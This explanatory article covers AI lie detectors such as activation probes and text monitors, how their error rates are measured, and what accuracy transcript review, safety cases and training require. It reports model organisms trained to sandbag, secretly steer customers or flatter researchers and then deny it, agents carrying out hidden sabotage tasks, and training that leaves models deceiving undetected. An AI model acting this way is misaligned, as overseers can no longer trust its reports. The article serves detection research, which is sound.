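# How reliable an AI lie detector must be for transcript review, safety cases and training

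## What an AI lie detector does and the three jobs it is given

An AI lie detector scores how likely it is that a language model believes its own statement is false. Language models are the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, and they can say one thing while knowing another, by ordinary tests of knowing. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, named New York City as the capital of France after simply being told to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that softer pressure also works. It used about 1,500 prompts that gave a model a reason to misstate a fact, and none of the leading models it charted stayed explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

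Asking a model whether it sabotaged a task, or has a goal its developers never intended, therefore cannot settle the matter. Researchers want lie detectors for three jobs: choosing which transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) people should read, supporting a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and shaping a model's behaviour during training. The accuracy a detector needs depends on the job, because the same mistake can be minor in one and disastrous in another.

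### What counts as a lie

Here, a lie is a statement that a model makes while believing it false. The subject model is the model whose statements are being checked. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group FAR.AI, defines lying formally. A response contains a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts at least one statement *s* for which Bel(¬*s* | *C*) holds, meaning that the model believes *s* is false given the context *C*. The context is everything before the response, including any reasoning the model wrote out.

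A statement is a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, whether or not the statement is true. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia makes an error if it answers "Sydney" and lies if it answers "Canberra", even though "Canberra" is correct. Ren and colleagues likewise count a mismatch between statement and belief as a lie, and a mismatch between belief and fact as an inaccuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues used a narrower definition, under which the answer also had to be wrong.

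The definition also excludes misleading truths. A coding agent that skipped half its tests and reports that "the tests I ran all passed" has not asserted anything it believes is false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

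Many people would add that a liar must mean to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. The paper draws on animal research to distinguish levels of deception. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and only she is deceiving strategically. Distinguishing the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's takes experiments that change what the audience believes and check whether the behaviour changes too, which is difficult even with dogs. Ren and colleagues include intent in their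 definition of lying, but they write it into their scenarios and do not test for it.

Leaving intent out makes the target easier to label, but the detector may flag falsehoods that fool nobody, such as lines in a role-play, and it misses statements that are true but misleading. To catch some of these misleading statements, Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its answers. The agent with the half-run tests must then either admit the omission or lie by explicitly denying it.

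Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The context may plainly contain the fact, as when a tool has just reported a failed test. The model may give one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer under pressure. Or the model could hardly have done well in training without learning the fact. In each case the belief is inferred from outside the model, so any measured error rate is only as reliable as the inferences used to label the examples.

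### How a probe works, and the alternatives

Much recent work uses probes, which are small classifiers whose input is the subject model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Building a simple probe takes four steps.

1. Collect labelled examples of lies and honest statements. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used pairs in which the model's answer is word for word the same and only the user's turn differs, one version telling the model to give false information. The wording of the answer then carries no clue to the label.
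2. Run the subject model over each example and record its activations at a chosen layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word) this gives a vector *h* of several thousand numbers.
3. Fit a linear classifier, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are chosen so that *s* comes out high on lies and low on honest statements. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and penalises confident mistakes most. The subject model itself does not change. With 4,096 activations, the whole probe is 4,097 numbers.
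4. Set a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a statement. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran their probes on ordinary answers to everyday instructions and placed the threshold so that about 1% of those answers exceeded it.

Bigger probes work on the same principle but read many layers and tokens at once. The largest that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained have around eight million parameters.

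Other detectors don't use the subject model's internals. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript and gives it a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100. It needs no labelled examples, but it can use only what the transcript contains. For *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's Deception Team trained a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a bad behaviour so that detectors can be tested on it. This one slipped the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions. The model convincingly denied this to a monitor that questioned it, unless the monitor supplied a password.

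A chain-of-thought judge is a text monitor that also sees the reasoning the subject model writes before answering. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the subject model had lied, and counted ratings of 8 or higher as lies. The judge works as long as the written reasoning reflects what the subject model is doing.

Follow-up questions are the oldest of these alternatives. Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, most of them unrelated to its subject, and rewound the conversation to the same point before each one. They then fed the answers to a logistic regression. The method doesn't require access to activations, so people can use it on models they don't control. Cooney and colleagues combined the method with a probe by asking the model whether it had lied in its last message and reading its activations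 at the yes or no.

### Counting the errors

However it works internally, a detector outputs a score and, once someone has set a threshold, a flag. Suppose a subject model makes 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. The base rate, the share of lies among everything checked, is then 10%. The table gives invented but plausible results for one detector at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Lies flagged | Lies missed | Honest, flagged | Honest, not flagged | TPR | FNR | FPR | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
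|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 | 50% | 50% | 1% | 85% | 0.745 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 20% | 5% | 64% | 0.875 |
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 95% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 0.875 |

In the middle row, the detector flags 80 of the 100 lies and 45 of the 900 honest statements. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies it flags, here 80%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of lies it misses, here 20%, and always equals 1 minus the TPR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest statements it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are lies, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision falls steeply when lies are rare, while the TPR and FPR do not depend on how common lies are.

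Plain accuracy would mislead here, since a detector that never flagged anything would classify 900 in 1,000 statements correctly. Balanced accuracy instead averages the TPR with the share of honest statements left unflagged, which gives (80% + 95%)/2, or 0.875. A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Going from strict to loose cuts missed lies from 50 to 5 but raises false alarms from 9 to 180. Reducing both takes a better detector. The middle and loose rows have the same balanced accuracy, even though the loose one produces four times as many false alarms, so a buyer cannot judge from balanced accuracy alone whether a detector suits the job.

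The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUROC) summarises them all in one number. AUROC equals the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest statement, so 0.5 again means chance. Connecting the three rows of the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because a badly placed threshold can make a good ranking look poor, which is a fair reason when comparing detectors in research.

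AUROC can hide poor performance at the low false positive rates (FPRs) that matter for deployment. The part of the curve where the FPR is below 1% is a hundredth of its width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught no lies at FPRs below 1%, and every lie at 1% and above, would have an AUROC of 0.99.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors on BashArena, a set of computing tasks in which an AI agent does a user's job and, in some runs, also follows instructions to carry out a hidden side task. Their probe scored each step by comparing the agent's activations on a scripted "No" and a scripted "Yes" to a question about hidden side tasks. If the agent was carrying out a side task, the "No" was a lie. With Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, as the agent, the probe had an AUROC of 0.980, and a text monitor built on Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.976. At a false positive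 rate of 1%, the probe flagged 73% of the sabotage steps and the Haiku monitor flagged 35%. A monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol had an AUROC of 0.937 but flagged none. More than 1% of the harmless steps had received its highest possible score, partly because blocked requests counted as maximum suspicion, so any threshold that flagged sabotage would also have flagged too many harmless steps.

### What each error costs

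When people use a detector to choose which transcripts to read, a false alarm wastes a reader's time. At the middle threshold, someone reads 125 statements, 45 of which are honest. If the detector misses a lie, other checks may still catch it, and a model that lies often gives the detector more chances to catch it lying. Reading time runs out first, so people usually set the threshold by how many false alarms they have time to read.

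In a safety case, a developer uses the absence of a detection as evidence that the model is honest. The developer asks the model whether it has some dangerous goal, the model says no, and if the detector does not fire, the safety case treats the denial as sincere. The false negative rate (FNR) therefore matters most, because a missed lie gives false assurance and could lead to the release of a dangerous system. False alarms still do harm, because a detector that flags honest denials cannot be used to clear an honest model, but the harm is limited to delay and further investigation.

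When a detector is used in training, both kinds of error affect what the model learns. If the developer lowers the model's reward whenever the detector flags a response, a false alarm penalizes an honest response, and a missed lie keeps its reward. Over many thousands of examples, the missed lies can teach the model to lie in ways the detector fails to catch. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy describes a failure of this kind, in which training with poor detectors left more than 80% of responses deceptive.

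Cooney and colleagues (June 2026) sort the uses of lie detection by how much evidence each requires. In what they call the "weak hope", a detector is one auditing tool among several. A moderate signal is enough, and it hardly matters if the detector responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically, because people follow up with other tools and their own judgement. Cooney and colleagues see a good case for aiming no higher than this, because people want to prevent harmful behaviour whatever the model believes, and because a model might have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to lie about it.

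The strong hope is that a detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a particular goal. The argument for aiming this high is that the most dangerous models may have to keep a goal in mind across many separate tasks to pursue it undetected. If a model takes a harmful action, evidence that it also holds a harmful goal suggests that it will try again and that the action was not just a one-time slip. High-confidence claims about a model's beliefs depend on the detector's false negative rate (FNR) and on the assumption that the FNR measured in tests carries over to real use. Cooney and colleagues judged the weak hope plausible but the strong hope well out of reach of current methods.

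Transcript review belongs under the weak hope and the safety case under the strong one. Training fits neither, because both hopes concern a subject model that stays fixed while the detector observes it. Cooney and colleagues did not train any model against their detectors. In training, the detector's output changes the model, so an error rate measured beforehand may no longer hold afterwards. FAR.AI's Deception Team supports this use only if detectors stay reliable under such pressure, and wrote in March 2026 that the research "is not there yet". A detector for training therefore needs its own requirement, which accounts for what the model learns when its lies go undetected.

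## Measuring a detector's error rates

Checking whether a detector meets a requirement such as "flag at least 90% of lies and at most 1% of honest statements" requires measuring both rates on statements already known to be lies or honest. The measurement takes five steps.

1. Collect statements by the subject model that appear to be lies, and honest statements of the same form.
2. Check that the model believed the opposite of each supposed lie at the moment it made it.
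3. Set the threshold on separate honest data, which the detector has not trained on and will not face in the test.
4. Run the detector on kinds of lie that played no part in building it.
5. Report the true positive rate (TPR) at a stated false positive rate (FPR), with the number of statements behind each.

A mistake at any step can make a mediocre detector look excellent or a good one look useless.

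### Collecting statements that are really lies

Researchers rarely see models lie spontaneously, so they induce lying by instruction, which takes fewer resources, or by training. Cooney and colleagues built a test set called Varied Deception from trivia questions that each tested model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked each question under two system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation), one encouraging honesty and one encouraging lying. The set has about 5,000 samples and uses 64 prompts of each kind. The motives for lying include pressure, roleplay and direct orders. Half the lying prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie when challenged, which makes the test harder for detectors that rely on follow-up questions.

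The alternative is to train a model organism that lies with no instruction in its context. This is closer to the case that worries safety researchers, in which a model picked up a hidden aim in training and conceals it.

A false statement may not be a lie. Smith and colleagues argued in November 2025 that test sets for deception mix real deception with reflexive responses, roleplay and changed beliefs.

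A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned only a habit tied to the name. Even if lying needs no intent to deceive, the wrong answer may not be a lie, because the model may not register it as false. Training may have taught it that the name changes which answer is right. Smith and colleagues give a subtler case, a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, but the summaries alone don't show whether this was concealment or a reflex to write harshly about some people.

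Roleplay is harder to rule out because so many test sets rely on it. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and has reason to hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied with a piece of fiction in which the agent swears that the documents are safe. MASK's rules count this reply as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but writing a character who lies is not lying. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models rated most of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

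A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini said it was Qwen and kept saying so under questioning. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. The first prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. Comparing a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure is therefore a reliable way to label lies only if the pressure didn't change the model's belief. More questioning may not distinguish a mistake from a lie, since a model that is keeping up a lie would also repeat it under questioning.

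Smith and colleagues considered dropping intent and looking only for statements the model believes are false, but concluded that all three problems recur in a new form. Researchers would no longer have to prove intent, but they would still have to show that the model believes its statement is false.

Wrong labels distort measured error rates. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight models that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes multiple-choice questions on hazardous science. It counts an answer as a lie if the model gets the question right under harmless phrasings and wrong under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the responses of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with the key on 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If that 34% were really honest answers to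 questions with wrong answer keys, a perfect detector would have a measured TPR of 66%.

### Showing what the model believes

Builders of model organisms have often skipped the second step. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and judged that none had strong enough evidence about what the models believed to test high-confidence claims. For three families, the builders had checked only that the model behaved as designed. One team's organisms deliberately underperform on tests, a behaviour called sandbagging, but the team wrote that they "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A detector that doesn't flag such a model's denial of sandbagging may be correct.

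Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable even before anyone modifies it. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, it gave false confessions on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built organisms from models that reason in writing before they answer. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 tidy them, and then fine-tuned the model on the transcripts with the prompt removed. The fine-tuned model behaves as though the prompt were still there. They did this for seven behaviours on two closely related Qwen models of 27 billion parameters, and discarded one version that would not lie consistently. The remaining 13 organisms all deny their behaviour when asked.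 In two of the seven behaviours, the model secretly assumes that the user is a woman or a man. In the others, it invents academic citations, answers maths questions wrongly in English, steers people away from harming animals, flatters anyone who seems to work at Anthropic, or talks up its own abilities.

To check the beliefs, the researchers discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief, and they set tasks outside the training data where the belief would matter but nobody asked about it. For example, the model that assumes a female user chose the feminine endings when asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. On tasks like this, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time on one Qwen model and 78% on the other. The Liars' Bench organism with a male-user secret did so 49% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned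 about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

These are better labels, but both Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity: showing that a model holds a belief it denies already means detecting a lie. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has exposed, and a detector may do well on those and badly on the rest. Nobody knows whether, or how much, lies that one method can expose are easier for other methods to detect. For example, when labels are filtered by chain of thought and the written reasoning is the only evidence, lies that the model never spelled out drop out of the test or, worse, enter it as honest statements. The test then can't show whether a detector also catches lies that the model hasn't put into words.

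Researchers can reduce this circularity but not remove it. They can show that the model holds the belief in several harmless contexts, take care not to suggest the answer when eliciting it, and combine the model's written reasoning with evidence from its behaviour or training. They should also state how they identified each lie in the test, because the measured TPR applies to lies of that sort.

### Setting the threshold

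Honest statements are easier to collect than lies, but a small mistake in using them can distort a detector's measured error rates just as much. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a linear probe, now often called the Apollo probe, with a reported TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it, they could reproduce that performance only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. When they set the threshold as the original paper described, the TPR on the same roleplay data was 73.2%.

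The probe scores each answer by averaging the scores of its tokens. The threshold should be the value that 1% of honest answers exceed, but the released code pooled the tokens of all the honest answers and took the value that 1% of those tokens exceeded. Correcting the threshold did not change the scores of the lies, so the resulting fall in the true positive rate (TPR) means that the pooled threshold was too low and that more than 1% of the honest answers would have exceeded it.

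Suppose, for example, that 98 of 100 honest answers are 200 tokens long and score low, while the other two are ten tokens long and score high. The short answers supply 20 of the 19,620 tokens, about 0.1%, so they barely affect the pooled threshold, which falls among the scores of the long answers. Both short answers exceed it, so the detector flags 2% of honest answers while its makers report 1%.

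A correctly calculated error rate can still be misleading if the honest data come from the wrong place. On two benchmarks for AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the honest steps of the test itself, which fixes the FPR in the test at 1%. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a user has to choose the threshold beforehand and can't know from such a test what FPR will result.

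In another of their experiments, they planted a supposed answer key that made models switch their answers to multiple-choice questions, and had a probe score the claim that the answer would have been the same without the key. This time they fixed the threshold in advance, at the score that 5% of honest statements from their own dataset exceeded. On most of the subject models, their largest probe flagged between 53% and 97% of the lies, with an actual FPR between 0% and 7%. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, two of their four probe designs had FPRs of 20% to 97% under the same procedure. A threshold meant to produce one false alarm in 20 can therefore flag nearly every honest answer when the subject model or the material changes. Anyone setting a requirement should ask for the FPR on honest statements from the intended use, measured after the threshold was fixed.

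### From prompted lies to trained ones

In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on prompted lies and then on their model organisms, and showed how much a new kind of lie can matter. The detectors were the GPT-5.5 Pro judge, the Apollo probe, a 50-question version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' unrelated-questions method, and Did-You-Lie, the probe that uses the model's answer to whether it had lied. The team retrained every detector except the judge for each subject model, including the organisms, but always on prompted lies.

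On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 open-weight models of 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The judge scored above 0.9 in balanced accuracy on most models that reason in writing, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't. Even after heavy tuning of data, design and settings, the best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the study, reached only 0.91.

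On the organisms, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought fell sharply. The figures below are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

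Each model organism answered questions about its hidden behaviour, where a denial was a lie, and control questions in the same form, where a denial was honest. For example, a model that secretly knew the user's gender had to say whether it knew the user's gender and, as a control, whether it knew the user's age.

The TPR minus the FPR equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so at a balanced accuracy of 0.52, the Apollo probe flagged lies only about 4 percentage points more often than honest denials. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that its scores still carried some information about which denials were lies. Much of the loss therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set using everyday answers and which suited these denials badly. The unrelated-questions method, by contrast, had lost most of the information about which denials were lies.

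The organisms differed from the prompted models both in being trained to lie and in what they lied about. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues gave the original gender-secret prompts to a Qwen model without this training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method again scored about 0.5, so they fail on this sort of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its failure on the organisms. A developer who tested that probe only on prompted lies would have missed this failure.

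The judge performed best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test design favoured it. The team kept only responses whose chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief, and the judge read that same chain of thought. This excluded lies that the model told without writing down what it knew, which give a judge of this kind the least evidence. The team also didn't ask the models to keep signs of lying out of their reasoning. The 0.82 therefore applies to lies that the chain of thought reveals, and is an upper estimate for any others. Even at 0.82, the difference between the judge's TPR and FPR is 64 points, 36 below a perfect detector's.

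The other detectors' low scores are also limited evidence. All 13 organisms come from two similar models and learned from transcripts generated with a prompt, so their lies may resemble prompted lies more than lies that emerge from ordinary training would.

### What larger probes and more data changed

Cooney and colleagues suggested that probes might improve if they used more than one layer and more varied training data. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported the effects of greatly increasing both. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), holds 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a lie. To avoid the problem of hidden beliefs, they trained only on falsehoods that the transcript itself exposes. About three quarters of the rows take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with a scripted yes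 or no. "No" is a lie if the earlier answer was honest, and "Yes" is a lie if it was dishonest, so a probe can't succeed by learning that one of the two words means lying. Claude Fable 5 checked the labels and estimated that 0.74% were wrong.

They trained four probe designs on these transcripts. All four take activations from six layers. The simplest averages six linear probes. The largest, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines information across layers and tokens. Accuracy on one agent benchmark was still rising with more data at 153,000 training rows.

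That benchmark was SHADE-Arena, which like BashArena gives an agent a hidden side task. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the gap was smaller (98.0% against 97.6%). The probe's advantage was again larger at low FPRs. At an FPR of 1% on SHADE-Arena, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps taken once the side task had begun, at least 25 percentage points more than a monitor built on the open-weight model Kimi K3. The result varied with the agent. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the best probe and a GPT-6.1 Sol monitor each flagged about 65%, and with Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the best probe flagged 46%.

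Two features of these tests make detection easier for the probes. First, the agents had instructions in their system prompts to pursue the side task, so these are prompted lies, and the probes use activations from a model with those instructions in its context. The text monitors never saw the instructions. Second, the probe's question on BashArena was about "a hidden side task", which is exactly what the test contains. A more general question, about doing anything the user did not ask for, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on this agent. That would put the best probe at about 0.95 or lower, below the text monitor's 0.976.

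The better evidence on trained lies comes from model organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven behaviours from the June study and trained an eighth organism, which steers enterprise customers towards renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. They compared its denial with the same denial from a model that has no such goal. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, and no text monitor could have told them apart. The axial probe flagged 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

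That result is the best of the eight by a wide margin. The next table shows the axial probe's performance on each organism when the honest statements are the organism's denials of goals it doesn't have.

| Hidden behaviour | Lies tested | AUROC | TPR at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 255 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 153 | 0.94 | 50% |
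| Assumes the user is a woman | 621 | 0.81 | 48% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 306 | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 108 | 0.91 | 37% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 456 | 0.83 | 25% |
| Promotes itself | 261 | 0.90 | 17% |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 282 | 0.63 | 5% |

The median TPR is 40%. A much simpler method, which asks the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probabilities it gives to "No" and "Yes", had a median of 39%. On these organisms, then, the more complex method improved little on asking the model directly.

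The Bird Labs organism also provides a control. When one line of the system prompt describes the user as a free-tier customer, the model has no hidden goal and its denial is true. The probe flagged only 2% of those denials, so it wasn't just reacting to the topic. This conditional behavior also creates a risk for auditors, because someone who questioned the model as a free-tier customer would hear an honest denial even though the model misleads enterprise customers.

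The maths organism shows this circularity. After the probe missed 95% of its lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether the model really believed, in that conversation, that it underperformed. They ran a second tool, which uses a language model to interpret activations, and it too caught only 6% of the lies. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They concluded that the probe was probably working and that the model did not necessarily hold the belief without the reminder. They may well be right, but a researcher who can reclassify misses as mislabelled examples after seeing the scores can make almost any detector look accurate, so researchers should decide which examples count as lies before the test. For an auditor, the result is the same either way, because the model denied a harmful habit that it had and the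 probe did not flag the denial.

The finding that probes lose most of their signal on trained lies has weakened since June. On the seven behaviours that both studies tested, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers to control questions, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that probe design explains about half of that gap when the comparison is with their best single-layer probe, and all of it when the comparison is with their worst. The two studies also used different questions and training data, and the newer one covered only one of the two Qwen models.

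Other objections from June still apply. Both teams kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed, so neither result covers lies that it doesn't reveal. Both teams also made their model organisms by training a model to imitate a prompted one. Neither team trained an organism to evade the detector, a step that Cooney and colleagues consider necessary before anyone bases a safety argument on these error rates.

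### Testing on kinds of lie the detector has not met

A detector in use will encounter lies that its makers did not anticipate, so the test should include some kinds that it was not trained on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that a probe trained with the Apollo probe's standard prompts scored an AUROC of 0.374 on the part of MASK that concerns well-known facts. This is worse than chance, so the probe tended to rate honest statements as more suspicious than lies. They also found that the kinds of deception varied widely across the test sets, which they see as a basic obstacle to one universal probe.

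They propose aiming probes at particular kinds of deception, and note that AI developers would want to separate worrying behaviour from harmless roleplay in any case. This suits someone who knows which lies matter, but it doesn't produce a better general detector. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied data from that work, its median balanced accuracy on Varied Deception fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. Because the same training data can help on one model and hurt on a similar one, a detector needs to be tested on each subject model.

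Liars' Bench tests this sort of generalisation. It found that existing detectors fail systematically on some types of lie, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used its data to study what an outside auditor would need. They trained small probes on four open-weight models and varied the number of examples, the size of the probe and how much of the model it could access, from the text of the reply to the hidden layers. For types of lie in the training data, access to one hidden layer helped most, and more data or a larger probe helped modestly. For types missing from the training data, larger probes still helped, but access to more layers did not always help.

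This fits the success of large probes in the FIBS study, although the probes Goyal and colleagues tested had at most 30,000 parameters rather than millions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also checked whether the variety or the quantity of training data was responsible. When they fixed the number of rows at 15,000 or more, drawing the rows from more families changed the AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.015, whereas adding rows helped every probe. Training on more kinds of lie may therefore improve detection of unfamiliar lies less than one would expect, at least when the test is agent sabotage.

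FIBS is mostly artificial, and other models wrote nearly all of its text. On 9 November 2026, FAR.AI followed it with *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several domains. The dataset is used to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on unfamiliar material as subject models grow. The second use is more informative for a buyer because the FIBS probes were built before the test existed.

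### Reporting the result

An average over many kinds of lie can hide a complete failure on one of them. Across the eight organisms above, the median AUROC is 0.91, but the TPR at an FPR of 2% ranges from 5% to 94%. A report should therefore give the TPR for each kind of lie at the FPR the job allows, and the requirement should apply to the kind the detector catches least often among those that matter.

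The number of honest statements in a test limits how low an FPR it can verify. The June study's maths test had 50 control questions. With one answer to each, a single false alarm makes the FPR 2%, so the test can't distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. Even with 500 honest statements, 5 false alarms give a measured FPR of 1% with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%.

Repeated answers to the same question add less evidence than answers to different questions, because a detector that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed for this with their organisms by resampling whole questions when they calculated the margins of error. They did not do so when they tested Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, and they warn that the margins for that test are too narrow. Its honest answers came from as few as two questions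 per model. The test also kept only answers that a judge rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The probes reached AUROCs of 98% or more on all but the smallest model, but those figures cover only the clearest cases, and a deployed detector would have to score the rest as well.

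## Flagging transcripts for human review: how many false alarms are affordable

A review team can read for only so many hours, and the requirement on its detector follows from that limit. If the team checks *N* transcripts and a share *b* of them contain a lie, the number it has to read is

flags = *N* × [*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR]

The first term counts the lies caught and the second counts the false alarms.

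If 100 of a million transcripts contain lies, a detector with a TPR of 73.2% at an FPR of 1% catches about 73 of them. Cooney and colleagues measured these rates for the Apollo probe on roleplay data. The detector also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest transcripts, or 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is 0.7%. At five minutes a transcript, one person would need about 840 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to read everything it flags. The table compares this detector with two better ones.

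| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision | Reading time | Reading per lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 73.2%, FPR 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% | 839 hours | 11.5 hours |
| TPR 96%, FPR 1% | 96 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 841 hours | 8.8 hours |
| TPR 73.2%, FPR 0.1% | 73 | 1,000 | 6.8% | 89 hours | 1.2 hours |

Raising the TPR to 96%, the figure reported for the Apollo probe, finds 23 more lies and adds two hours of reading. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% finds no more lies but reduces the reading almost tenfold. Nearly everything the detector checks is honest, so whether the team has time to read what it flags depends almost entirely on the FPR.

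Rearranging the formula gives the requirement. A team that can read *R* transcripts needs

FPR ≤ (*R* − *N* × *b* × TPR) / (*N* × (1 − *b*))

One person can read 480 transcripts in a 40-hour week, so the limit is (480 − 73)/999,900, or about 0.04%. When lies are rare, *R*/*N* is close enough (here 0.048%) and is easier to use, because *R* and *N* are known and the base rate usually isn't.

A detector with a precision of 0.7% may still be worth using. Someone who read 10,072 transcripts at random would expect to find one lie, while someone who read the same number of flagged transcripts would expect to find 73. Finding each lie this way takes 11.5 hours of reading, which would be worthwhile for evidence that a widely used agent sabotages its work but not for another exaggerated claim about test coverage.

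### The same monitor at two base rates

A detector's precision measured where lies are common does not hold where they are rare. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, as cited by the think tank AEI, reports results for a monitor that reads chains of thought. OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. The monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses (its true positive rate), and 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive (its precision).

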